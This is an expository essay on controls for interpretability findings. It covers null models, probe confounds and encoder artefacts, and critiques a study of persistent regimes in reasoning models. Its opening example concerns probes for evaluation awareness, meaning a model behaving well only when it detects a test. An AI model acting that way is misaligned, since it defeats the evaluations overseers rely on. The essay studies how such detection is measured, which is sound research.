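# Controls for interpretability findings: ruling out correctness, representation learning and modelling priors as explanations of structure in model activations

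## How structure is found in activations and what else could produce it

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called an activation. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens, and each layer produces one activation per token. Researchers treat each activation as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Interpretability researchers try to explain networks from the inside, often by collecting many activations and looking for structure among them, such as a cluster of points, a direction that sorts the points by meaning, a circle, or a stretch of text during which the activations stay in one region. They usually attribute this structure to the network's own computation, but it can also come from the choice of inputs, the software that draws the picture, or luck over many tests. Researchers run controls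 to distinguish between these causes.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) gave a famous example from neuroscience of what goes wrong without controls. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and looked for regions that responded. Of the 8,064 voxels (small volumes) they searched, 16 were significant, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. This analysis had not corrected for multiple comparisons. At a threshold of one in a thousand, 8,064 tests should yield about eight false positives from noise alone. After correction, no voxels were significant, even at a much looser threshold.

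### One analysis from end to end

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model can tell when it is being tested, because a test is worthless if the model behaves well only during it. The researcher needs a set of test questions and a set of ordinary requests. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) took the questions from three public benchmarks and the requests from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. The benchmark questions were longer (a median of 248 characters, against 113 for the requests), so Devbunova sampled requests to match their lengths.

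Next comes the recording. Devbunova ran the prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and saved the activation at the last token of each prompt, at ten different layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this activation is a running sum. Layer $\ell$ takes the vector $h_{\ell-1}$ from the layer below and adds the output of an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and then that of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at one position:

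$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the sum after the attention step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, unrolls the formula down to the first layer. The vector at a late layer equals the input token's vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. Some of this may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it.

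Devbunova trained a probe on these activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from the activation alone. A linear probe has the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$. The analyst fits $W$ and $b$ to labelled examples, and $g$ turns the score $Wh + b$ into a prediction. At layer 24, the probe classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation and none of the chat requests. This result alone does not show that the model represents being tested.

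Devbunova then had a second language model rewrite chat requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems that didn't mention a test. The probe also classed 94.5% of these as evaluation. A formal academic tone without the benchmark format had almost no effect on the probe, so it had mostly learned to detect the format of benchmark questions.

The inputs caused the problem in that study, and features other than layout can do the same. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the task text identical to the byte and changed only the words around it, using six ways of announcing a test and six of suggesting ordinary use. For each of the 36 combinations, Noël subtracted the mean activation under ordinary use from the mean under test to get an "evaluation" direction, then scored how well it separated a fixed set of other prompts. Two published studies disagree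 on whether this score rises or falls as models get larger. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and size was +0.94 with one choice of wording and −0.82 with another. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slope for a given wording reproduced well on separate halves of the scoring items, so noise is a poor explanation. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score.

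Researchers have nearly as much freedom in how they record activations. Published descriptions of the method do not specify which layers to include, whether to drop blank tokens before averaging, or which newline character the prompt file uses. Noël tried 12 variants that all fitted the published description, and these choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

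Activations can have thousands of dimensions, so many analyses first compress them into fewer. The analyst's map from activations to fewer dimensions is called the encoder. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the points vary most. t-SNE, a nonlinear method, aims to keep near neighbours close together in a flat picture but preserves large distances much less well. In *Current Projection Methods-Induced Biases at Subgroup Detection for Machine-Learning Based Data-Analysis*, Lötsch and Ultsch (2019) ran t-SNE eight times on 4,002 points spaced evenly over a sphere, changing only the random seed. The data contained no groups, but some runs showed clearly separate clusters, and the number of clusters varied. Neither PCA nor an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and restore it, showed any clusters. A different t-SNE setting removed the false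 clusters but gave a poor picture of a dataset with two real groups, so choosing the right setting required already knowing whether the data had groups. In biology, *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* warns that t-SNE and a related method, UMAP, can suggest trajectories that do not exist.

If the question is about change over time, the analyst may fit a model of hidden states in place of a probe. In a switching dynamical system a hidden discrete state $z_t$, the regime, selects the rule by which the compressed vector $x$ moves from one step to the next:

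$$x_{t+1} = A_{z_t} x_t + b_{z_t} + \text{noise}$$

The analyst chooses how many regimes the statistical model has, and the fit will usually use all of them whether or not the network has regimes. The analyst can also build in a prior, an assumption that favours some solutions before any data come in. If a regime continues into the next step with probability $p$, its runs last $1/(1-p)$ steps on average, so a prior centred on $p = 0.95$ favours runs of 20 steps. Researchers who report long-lasting states in reasoning models have to show that the prior did not produce them.

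Trying thirty layers and several encoders and reporting the best result repeats the mistake of the salmon analysis, unless the statistics correct for the number of combinations tried. A pattern that separates two groups of outputs may also reflect some other difference between them, such as how often the network answered correctly.

### Two meanings of "representation learning"

Critics sometimes say that a finding merely reflects representation learning. This can mean two things, because an interpretability study often contains two systems that learn to encode data, the network under study and the analyst's encoder. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish them by using one symbol for activations and another for the output of a learned map $\phi$ applied to them. A pattern in the map's output, $\phi(h)$, may not exist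 in the activations $h$.

Contrastive learning shows how much the analyst can contribute. Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*, trained a contrastive encoder on recordings from the hippocampus of rats on a 1.6-metre track. For each moment $x$ the analyst picks a partner $y_+$ that should end up close by, such as another moment at the same position, and a set of other moments $y_1, \dots, y_n$ that should end up far away. Training then minimises

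$$-\psi(x, y_+) + \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\psi(x, y_i)}$$

where $\psi$ measures similarity after encoding. The left-hand term draws the chosen pair together, and the sum pushes the other moments away. With position as the criterion, the encoder produced a smooth loop that followed the track. When the researchers shuffled the labels the loop disappeared, and the median error in reading off the rat's position rose from 5.8 to 44.7 centimetres. So the loop did depend on a real link between neural activity and behaviour. The shuffled version still had a shape, though. Its topology was that of an evenly covered sphere, which is roughly what one should expect from an objective that pushes points apart and has no real pairs to hold together. Pairing by time has a bias of its own: an analyst who pairs each moment with its neighbours in time rewards the encoder for making consecutive steps look alike,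 and that favours slow, lasting states.

Structure that a network's own training leaves in its activations is real, but it can be hard to interpret. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, an easy one (a linear function) and a hard one (a highly nonlinear function). The network reported both correctly on new data. Yet in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%, and a PCA plot showed clear clusters for the easy feature and no visible trace of the hard one. This is partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up a larger share of the activations. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Features that are common in the training data get a similar advantage. The clusters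 in such a plot are not an artefact of PCA, but their size is a poor guide to how much the network relies on the feature.

An analyst who suspects that the encoder produced the structure can try another encoder, go back to the raw activations, or feed the encoder data without structure. These checks can't rule out the network's training as the explanation. That requires comparing networks with different weights, training data or objectives.

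### What a control can rule out

A confound is a factor other than the claimed one that could produce the same observation, as benchmark layout did in Devbunova's study. A control repeats the analysis with one possible cause removed or held fixed. A null model is a system or dataset built to lack the claimed structure, and the analyst runs the same analysis on it for comparison. The dead salmon and the points on the sphere were both null models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the salmon test on a language model with random weights and lists several other null models that are easy to build, including shuffled labels, randomly rotated activations and partly trained networks.

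The logic is the same in each case. A researcher observes a pattern and claims that C produced it. A rival explanation is that R did. The control creates a situation in which the two explanations predict different results:

| What the control does | If C produced the pattern | If R produced the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Removes R and keeps C | The pattern stays | The pattern goes |
| Removes C and keeps R | The pattern goes | The pattern stays |

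The rewritten chat requests belong in the bottom row because they had the layout but contained no test, and the probe still classified them as "evaluation". Real results are often less clear, since a pattern may shrink without disappearing, and a poorly designed control can damage C as well as R.

Passing a control rules out only one alternative explanation. Devbunova also trained a probe on all four combinations of layout and purpose, so that layout no longer predicted the label. This probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational test items. Layout cannot explain this result, but all the "ordinary use" prompts originally came from ShareGPT and all the "evaluation" prompts from other datasets, so a probe that had learned to recognise the source of a text could do just as well. In the journal version of the salmon study, Bennett and colleagues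 likewise acknowledge that correcting for multiple comparisons does not address researchers selecting voxels by the same measure they then report, or signals that correlate with themselves over time.

### Present, learned, used

A pattern that survives its controls can still support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the information is present, meaning that someone with access to the activations can recover it. A probe that works on new examples shows this, but not necessarily which information it recovers. For example, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that may rely on the identity of the word and recover the category only as a by-product.

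Further evidence is needed to claim that training put the information in the activations. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses the word "emergent" only for information that training put there, and requires probes to do better on the trained network than on an untrained one of the same architecture. The difference can be very small. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which examines a network that designs molecules, probes predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on a copy with random weights. Only the trained network could produce good molecules, so training had changed the network in ways these probes did not detect.

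The strongest of the three claims is that the network uses the information, which does not follow from the information being present. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", an early training checkpoint of the model Pythia-1B scored the wrong continuation, "is", above "are". When He, Shen and colleagues (2026) decoded the same activation with the finished model's output layer in *Learning to Read Out*, "are" scored higher. The activation contained the information the task required, but the checkpoint's own output layer could not yet turn it into the right prediction.

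To show use, researchers intervene: they change activations while the network runs and see whether the output changes as the claim predicts. One method removes the direction $w$ that a probe has found,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

and another, activation patching, copies part of an activation from one input into the run on a different input. The results can differ sharply from what a probe suggests. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a true/false probe on the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into many smaller features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the answers. An equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and random ones 1%.

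Each of these claims does not always imply the one before it, because a trained network may well use information that random weights would also have carried forward. Interventions have limits too. If deleting information changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out. If the deletion does change something, the conclusion applies only to the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusing harmful requests. An edit that makes a model refuse shows that editing at that place affects refusal on the prompts tried, but the researcher may have found either the mechanism behind refusal or only one of several ways to trigger it.

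## Persistent states in reasoning models: one finding and its controls

A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and the model it was trained from is its base model. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares four pairs of reasoning and base models and concludes that the extra training reorganises how activations change over the course of a solution. According to the paper, a reasoning model works in one hidden mode for several sentences and then moves to another, while its base model switches in a less organised way. The abstract states that correctness, representation learning and modelling priors do not explain this structure. The researchers ran four controls to support this claim and published enough numbers for a reader to check the controls against one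 another.

### From a written solution to a sequence of regimes

In three of the pairs, the reasoning model learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The base models in these pairs are Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). The fourth pair consists of the base model Qwen2.5-32B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The questions come from GSM8K and SVAMP (school word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). Each model writes a solution, called a trace. The researchers split it into sentences at the punctuation and save the activation $h_t$ at the last token of sentence $t$, so each trace becomes a sequence of vectors, one per sentence.

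CEBRA, the contrastive encoder that Schneider and colleagues built for brain recordings, compresses each vector $h_t$ into a lower-dimensional unit vector $x_t$. Training minimises nearly the same contrastive loss as in the rat study, with the similarity $\psi(x_t, x) = x_t^\top x/\tau$, where the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss pulls each sentence's vector towards that of a neighbouring sentence in the same trace and pushes it away from those of distant sentences in that trace or sentences from other problems.

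The next step is to fit a switching dynamical system to these vectors. The system is in one of $K$ regimes at each step and moves from regime $i$ to regime $j$ with probability $T_{ij}$, so the diagonal entries $T_{ii}$ are the self-transition probabilities. Each regime $k$ has its own linear rule, given by $A_k$ and $b_k$, and its own spread of Gaussian noise. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson, 2025) had already fitted such a model to PCA-compressed sentence-level activations. A single linear rule left errors that fell into several clusters, which suggested more than one rule.

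The regimes and the rules are both unknown, so Harrasse and colleagues estimate them by expectation-maximisation. Given a guess at the rules, the algorithm passes forwards and backwards through each trace to compute the probability $\gamma_t(k)$ that regime $k$ was active at sentence $t$. It then refits each $A_k$ and $b_k$ by least squares, weighting every sentence by $\gamma_t(k)$, and re-estimates $T$ from the expected number of transitions. After 50 rounds, it assigns each sentence its most probable regime.

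The researchers choose $K$ by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises parameters:

$$\mathrm{BIC}(K) = -2\log L_K + n_K \log N$$

$L_K$ is the likelihood of the fitted model, $n_K$ its number of free parameters and $N$ the number of observations. The lowest value wins.

Four metrics then summarise the result. Persistence is the share of steps at which the regime stays the same. The effective number of states is the exponential of the entropy of regime use, so it equals $K$ when all $K$ regimes occur equally often. The total variation distance (TVD) measures how far each row of $T$ is from a uniform distribution over the next regime. The spectral gap is $1-|\lambda_2|$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of $T$. It is small when the starting regime affects the probabilities of later regimes for many steps.

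### The headline comparison

These are the averages over the four datasets, with the base model on the left of each arrow and the reasoning model on the right:

| Pair | Effective states | Persistence | TVD | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.24 → 0.07 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
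| Qwen2.5/QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.14 → 0.11 |

Despite the paper's title, persistence rises clearly only for Llama and, to a lesser extent, for the 32B pair. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge that it varies across models and treat the rise in TVD as their most consistent result.

But TVD measures little beyond $p$, the probability that a regime continues, and $K$, the number of regimes. If a regime that doesn't continue is equally likely to move to each of the others, the TVD between its row and the uniform row is exactly $p - 1/K$. For Qwen-14B, this formula gives 0.45 and 0.60, while the reported values are 0.43 and 0.58. All eight TVD values in the table are within 0.02 of what the formula gives. For the two smaller Qwen pairs, $p$ barely changes, so nearly all of the rise in TVD comes from the larger number of regimes.

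The effective number of states may just be the chosen $K$. The value for Llama's reasoning model on GSM8K is 4.40 ± 0.49, which is exactly the mean and standard deviation of five runs that chose 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5 regimes. Other entries are 3.00 ± 0.00, and a value computed from an entropy would rarely be a whole number. If the column does report $K$, the most consistent finding for the Qwen pairs is that BIC picks more regimes for the reasoning model.

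BIC can select more regimes simply because there is more text. The gain in log-likelihood from an extra regime grows in proportion to the number of sentences, $N$, while the penalty grows only with $\log N$. If the embedding has three dimensions, for example, going from three regimes to four adds 24 parameters. With 2,000 sentences, BIC favours the fourth regime only if it improves the log-likelihood by 0.046 per sentence. With 20,000 sentences, 0.006 is enough. Reasoning models usually write much longer solutions than their base models, so the same number of problems gives them a larger $N$. Fitting the regimes to the same number of sentences from each model would remove this advantage.

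### The number of regimes can reverse the result

Persistence also depends on $K$, and Harrasse and colleagues prove a theorem about this. Suppose the true system has three regimes and the analyst asks for five. The fitting procedure can split one true regime into three copies that all follow the same rule. The copies predict identical activations, so the data contain no information about how often the system passes from one copy to another. Yet each passage counts as a switch. If the true regime $r$ takes up a share $\pi_r$ of the time, measured persistence falls by

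$$\pi_r\, T_{rr}\,(1-\bar\delta)$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average probability that, when regime $r$ continues, it continues in the same copy. Take three equally common regimes, each with a self-transition probability of 0.80, and let the copies alternate at random, so that $\bar\delta = 1/3$. Persistence drops from 0.80 to 0.62, though nothing about the activations has changed. No comparison of likelihoods can tell the two descriptions apart, and so persistence is not identified when $K$ is too large. BIC's penalty on parameters gives some protection, because it counts the copies as wasted parameters. An analyst who fixes $K$ by hand loses that protection.

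Two of the controls fix $K$ at 5, the one for correctness and the one for the encoder's pairs. For the Qwen base models, BIC usually picks two or three. The table shows the four settings, out of sixteen, in which BIC-selected regimes give the base model the higher persistence. The right-hand column gives the same settings with $K=5$ and the standard encoder:

| Setting | Regimes by BIC | Persistence, BIC | Persistence, $K=5$ |
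|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 3.6 → 6.6 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.74 → 0.82 |
| Qwen-14B, SVAMP | 2.4 → 7.4 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.54 → 0.84 |
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 2.0 → 5.2 | 0.88 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.76 |
| Qwen-1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 2.0 → 7.0 | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.67 → 0.85 |

The sign flips in all four. Fixing $K$ lowered persistence for the two Qwen base models on every dataset, by 0.06 to 0.29, as expected from the theorem if five regimes are too many. It raised persistence for the reasoning models in six of eight cases and lowered it by at most 0.02 in the other two. BIC had often picked more than five regimes for these models, and merging two regimes turns every switch between them into a stay. For Llama, where BIC picks four or five regimes in most settings, fixing $K$ raised persistence in some cases and lowered it in others, without a pattern.

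A difference in layer could also cause the reversals. The BIC figures come from the last layer of each network, although Harrasse and colleagues argue elsewhere for using middle layers, because late activations collapse towards a few modes of next-token prediction. The table for $K=5$ does not name a layer. They also report averages over the middle and last layers, where Qwen-14B on GSM8K has 0.85 for the base model and 0.78 for the reasoning model. The difference between the base and reasoning models keeps its sign in the other three settings too, so the choice of layer probably does not explain the reversals.

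The BIC figures are not a fair comparison either, because having fewer regimes tends to raise persistence. A model with one regime has a persistence of 1 by definition, and a model with two has few ways to switch. Seven regimes with a persistence of 0.76 may well reflect more order in time than two with 0.89. The theorem also assumes that a true switching system exists, which nobody has shown for language models. A fairer test would compare both models at the same $K$, kept low enough that neither needs spare regimes, and would compare each result with the same model's result on the sentences in random order.

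### Problems that both models solved

Reasoning models answer more questions correctly, so persistence might be a feature of correct solutions in general. To test this, Harrasse and colleagues kept only the GSM8K problems that both models in a pair had solved, which left 1,065 for Qwen-1.5B and 1,116 for Qwen-14B. The other three datasets had too few such problems for a reliable fit.

| Pair | Self-transition | Mean run, in sentences |
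|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.56 → 0.69 | 2.18 → 4.73 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.71 → 0.90 | 2.86 → 8.65 |

The difference remains after matching, so correctness alone can't account for it in these two pairs on this dataset. Matching narrowed the gap in run length for Qwen-1.5B from 3.96 sentences on all the traces to 2.55, and widened it slightly for Qwen-14B. The control leaves out Llama, the pair with the clearest rise in persistence, and it uses $K=5$ although BIC favours fewer regimes for both base models. Matching on correctness also selects the easier problems, a general weakness of this kind of control.

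"Self-transition" also has a different definition here. In the main comparison it is the share of steps at which the regime stays the same, while in this control it is the unweighted average of the diagonal of $T$, so a rare regime counts as much as a common one. The two values can differ considerably. A self-transition probability of 0.69 implies runs of about 3.2 sentences, but the measured mean for the Qwen-1.5B reasoning model is 4.73, which requires the regime to continue at at least 79% of steps.

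None of the four controls matches the traces on length, and length alone could produce numbers like these. Suppose every solution a model writes passes once through five regimes in a fixed order, from reading the problem to stating the answer. In a 12-sentence solution, 4 of the 11 steps between sentences are switches, so persistence is 0.64. In a 40-sentence solution organised the same way, 4 of the 39 steps are switches and persistence is 0.90. Length also affects mean run length, because no run can be longer than its trace. A regime that continues with probability 0.9 at each step would average ten sentences in an endless text, but only about four when runs are pooled over many six-sentence traces.

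Researchers could match pairs of solutions by sentence count, or measure runs as a share of the whole trace. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) takes the second approach to a related problem, aligning traces of different lengths by relative position and comparing activations only within the same question and phase.

### Sentences in random order

Harrasse and colleagues next shuffled the sentences within each trace and refitted the switching model without changing the encoder's output. Shuffling keeps the same activations but destroys their order. On GSM8K, mean run length fell from 7.98 sentences to 3.04 for the Qwen-14B reasoning model and from 3.20 to 1.96 for its base model. The gap between reasoning and base models was larger in the original order than in the shuffled order for all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

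The shuffled runs also give a baseline, because a model that spends most of its time in one regime will have long runs whatever the order of its sentences. The Llama base model's runs on GSM8K averaged 6.48 sentences before shuffling and still averaged 4.55 after. The ratio of true to shuffled run length is therefore more informative. Across the six comparisons on GSM8K and MATH-500, it lies between 1.1 and 1.6 for base models and between 1.9 and 3.2 for reasoning models. This is the best evidence in the study that reasoning models' traces have more order in time than base models' traces. That order could still be smooth drift rather than discrete states, since shuffling destroys both.

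The same table contains a result that fits the main claim less well. It reports how much better the switching model predicts the next step than a single linear rule does, as a difference in $R^2$, the share of variance explained:

| Pair | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.062 → 0.049 | 0.072 → 0.035 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.075 → 0.061 | 0.068 → 0.064 |
| Llama-8B | 0.088 → 0.039 | 0.116 → 0.042 |

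In all six cases, regimes add less for the reasoning model than for the base model. If reasoning training produced richer regimes that govern the activations, one would expect the opposite. The smaller gain does not appear to arise because one linear rule already predicts the reasoning model well and leaves little room for improvement. In the study's middle-layer results on GSM8K and SVAMP, the full switching model explains 24 to 48% of the variance in reasoning models and 45 to 65% in base models, so reasoning traces are less predictable from one sentence to the next even when regimes are included.

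After shuffling, the gain turns negative, falling as low as −0.437. The paper presents this as proof that the regimes depend on order. But a switching model includes the single linear rule as the special case where all regimes are identical, so a large negative gain suggests overfitting or a mismatch between how the model was fitted and how it was scored. The equations contain a possible mismatch. In the main text, the regime at sentence $t$ sets the rule for reaching sentence $t+1$, but in the fitting procedure the regime at $t+1$ does. This difference would have little effect while regimes persist, but a large effect once neighbouring sentences have unrelated regimes.

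### Random pairs, PCA and the encoder

CEBRA learned to place neighbouring sentences close together, which could create persistence by itself. Harrasse and colleagues retrained it with partners drawn at random from non-adjacent sentences of the same trace, then fitted the switching model to the sentences in their true order with $K=5$. The reasoning model still had higher self-transition than the base model in all 12 settings. The margin ranged from 0.01 (Qwen-14B on MATH-500) to 0.43 (Qwen-1.5B on SVAMP), and it was larger than under the original training in nine settings. The adjacency objective therefore did not create the difference between the models, but it did contribute to self-transition, especially in base models. Without it, self-transition in Qwen-14B's base model fell from 0.74 to 0.50 on GSM8K.

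But the random partners still come from the same trace, so the encoder can lower its loss by learning to recognise which trace a sentence belongs to. If all the sentences of a solution land in one small region, they will tend to share a regime, and persistence will be high even if there are no modes of reasoning. Schneider and colleagues discuss the choice of where to draw partners from in their paper on CEBRA. If an analyst pairs moments across trials and treats trial identity as irrelevant, the embedding no longer encodes which trial a moment came from. The corresponding control here would pair sentences from different solutions.

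Replacing CEBRA with PCA, which uses no contrastive pairs, led the switching model to break the traces into many short regimes with markedly lower persistence. Harrasse and colleagues say that the qualitative difference between base and reasoning models remained, which supports their case. They also describe the PCA regimes as fragmented and prefer CEBRA because it balances predictive fit with structured regimes. This comes close to choosing the encoder for the property that the study then reports. Since PCA is also a reasonable encoder and the lasting states largely disappear under it, their length depends at least partly on the choice of encoder.

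The paper derives a criterion for when CEBRA should beat PCA, based on how well separated the regimes are. Reasoning models met it in 16 of 24 cases and base models in 4 of 16. The paper presents this as a necessary and sufficient condition for lower prediction error, but the criterion compares two upper bounds on the error, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error. Even if the criterion were valid, these results would mean that the CEBRA encoder suits reasoning models better than base models.

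There is also a theoretical reason to doubt regimes fitted after contrastive encoding. González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, prove that a contrastive encoder without a model of the dynamics can't recover the rule by which a system moves. Such an encoder compares $x_t$ with $x_{t+1}$ directly, which in effect assumes that the system stays put apart from noise. In simulations with real switching, the plain encoder recovered the hidden positions with an $R^2$ of 76.8%, compared with 99.5% when the encoder and a switching model trained together. Harrasse and colleagues trained the encoder first and fitted regimes afterwards, as in the weaker condition. The plain encoder succeeded in simulations where noise was large relative to the movement, and activations may be similarly noisy. Recovery was also less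 accurate when regimes changed often, and the base models change regime at a fifth to nearly half of all steps. If short regimes are harder to recover, the base models would look less organised than they are.

### The persistence prior

The estimate of the transition matrix includes a Dirichlet prior of strength $\kappa$, which works like adding imaginary observations:

$$\hat T_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} + \kappa}{\sum_j (c_{ij} + \kappa)}$$

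Here $c_{ij}$ is the expected number of moves from regime $i$ to regime $j$. Harrasse and colleagues describe the prior as encouraging persistence. When they varied $\kappa$ from 5 down to 0 in 24 combinations, the number of effective states changed by at most 0.10, TVD by at most 0.0093 and the spectral gap by at most 0.0092. The table omits self-transition, the quantity at issue, but a large change in it is unlikely because TVD tracks it closely.

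A more basic problem is that the formula adds $\kappa$ to every entry of the row, whereas a prior in favour of persistence would add it only to the diagonal. As written, the prior pulls all the probabilities towards $1/K$ and so favours random switching. If $K=5$ and a regime continued in 700 of 1,000 observed steps, then $\kappa=5$ would lower the estimate from 0.700 to 0.688. This prior could not have produced persistence at any strength, so it is unsurprising that removing it made no difference.

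Setting $\kappa=0$ does not remove the stronger assumption that discrete regimes exist, and a good fit does not test it. In *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016) fitted an extended switching model to the Lorenz system, which has three smooth equations and no discrete states. The model still approximated the motion well, because its regimes divided the curved path into nearly straight pieces. When González Laiz and colleagues modelled the same system, their fit kept improving as they added regimes, up to about 200. For a smooth process, the best number of regimes mostly reflects how finely the data allow the analyst to divide the path.

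Harrasse and colleagues test whether the regimes form a Markov chain, in which the next regime depends only on the current one. In such a chain, the two-step transition matrix equals $T^2$, the square of the one-step matrix. Reasoning models came closer to this than randomly permuted sequences did. But a random sequence is also a Markov chain, one in which the current regime doesn't matter, and it departs from the equality only through sampling noise. The test also divides the error by the size of the two-step matrix, which is 1 for random switching and $\sqrt{K}$ for a system with $K$ regimes that never switches (2.2 with five regimes), so persistence automatically improves the score.

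### Whether the regimes match stages of reasoning

The regimes would be more convincing if they matched recognisable kinds of work. Harrasse and colleagues had a language model label every sentence with a stage, such as setting up the problem, computing or checking. In the Qwen-1.5B reasoning model, one regime contained 78% of the sentences about uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work, while final answers mostly fell in another. These percentages should be compared with the regime's share of all sentences, since a regime that contained 70% of all sentences would contain about 70% of each stage by chance.

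Gupta and Kumar, in *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, used a measure that allows for this, normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated labels and 1 for identical ones. They fitted switching models to 997 traces from the same Llama reasoning model, and the score between regimes and phases never exceeded 0.005. The regimes instead followed position in the trace and the type of token. Gupta and Kumar worked at layer 16 and had no base model for comparison, so their result does not contradict the difference in persistence, but it suggests that the regimes may reflect position. Position changes slowly, so regimes that follow it would persist, remain after matching on correctness and disappear after shuffling.

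Harrasse and colleagues also found that the regimes' transition matrices are similar across GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro, with a similarity score of at least 0.85. They give no baseline for this score either. By their formula, two four-regime systems score 0.88 if one stays in its current regime with probability 0.70 at each step, the other does so with probability 0.85, and both otherwise switch at random.

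### Interventions on training, labels and activations

Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and fitted the switching model at several points during training. This is the most direct test of whether reasoning training induces persistent states, because only the training changes. The number of regimes rose from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 2 to 9 on MATH-500 within the first quarter of training. Self-transition fell, so the experiment does not support the paper's title. They suggest that training for longer, or updating all the weights instead of a small add-on, might restore it. The fall could also be another effect of the growing number of regimes.

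A second experiment, the state swap, keeps the fitted rules but randomly assigns them to the wrong regimes. Prediction got much worse in every model, and the authors conclude that the regimes are functionally necessary. Almost any fitted mixture would pass this test. If an analyst cuts a smooth curve into five pieces and fits a line to each, swapping the lines ruins the fit, because each line was fitted to its own piece. The swap changes only the analyst's model and doesn't run the network, so it can't show whether the network uses the regimes. Running the same swap on regimes fitted to artificial data without discrete states would show how large a drop to expect when no such states exist.

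A comparison of rules across models has a similar weakness. Replacing the reasoning model's own rules with rules fitted to the base model reduced predictive fit by 25.1% on average, while the reverse swap reduced it by 17.4%. The researchers infer that reasoning training adds organisation to a scaffold already present in the base model. But these are relative losses, and reasoning models start from a lower fit. In absolute terms, the loss was larger on the base model in three of the six settings.

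The transplant does change a running network. Every 20 tokens, the researchers encode the base model's current activation, find the nearest regime of the reasoning model and look up the most likely next regime. They then compute how the predicted next position would shift if that regime were nearly certain, convert the shift $\Delta x$ back into activation space with a linear map $W$, and add

$$\Delta h = 8\,\frac{\Delta x\, W}{\lVert \Delta x\, W \rVert}\,\min(1,\ 0.1\lVert h\rVert)$$

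Whenever the activation $h$ is longer than 10 units, the push has length 8, regardless of the size of the shift the fitted model predicted. Since regimes persist, the most likely next regime is usually the current one, so most pushes favor staying in it. The researchers apply the pushes at the last layer, where no later layer processes the altered activation, and it affects the rest of the solution only through the next token the reasoning model writes.

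The evaluation used problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the pushes, the share of problems solved at least once in eight new attempts rose from 0 to 0.60 for Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K and to 0.46 for Llama. The other four reported settings reached 0.22 to 0.33. Each contains between 27 and 50 problems.

The baseline is zero because the selected problems are those the base model failed eight times in a row. If the model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, it has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight attempts without any intervention. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unaltered model would solve 47% of the selected problems in eight more attempts. Success rates on hard problems are probably closer to zero, which would lower that figure, but measuring the difference would require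 rerunning the unsteered model. Harrasse and colleagues report neither such a rerun nor a test with pushes of the same size in random directions. Eight attempts count as a success if any one is right, so a disturbance that merely makes the answers more varied could raise the score.

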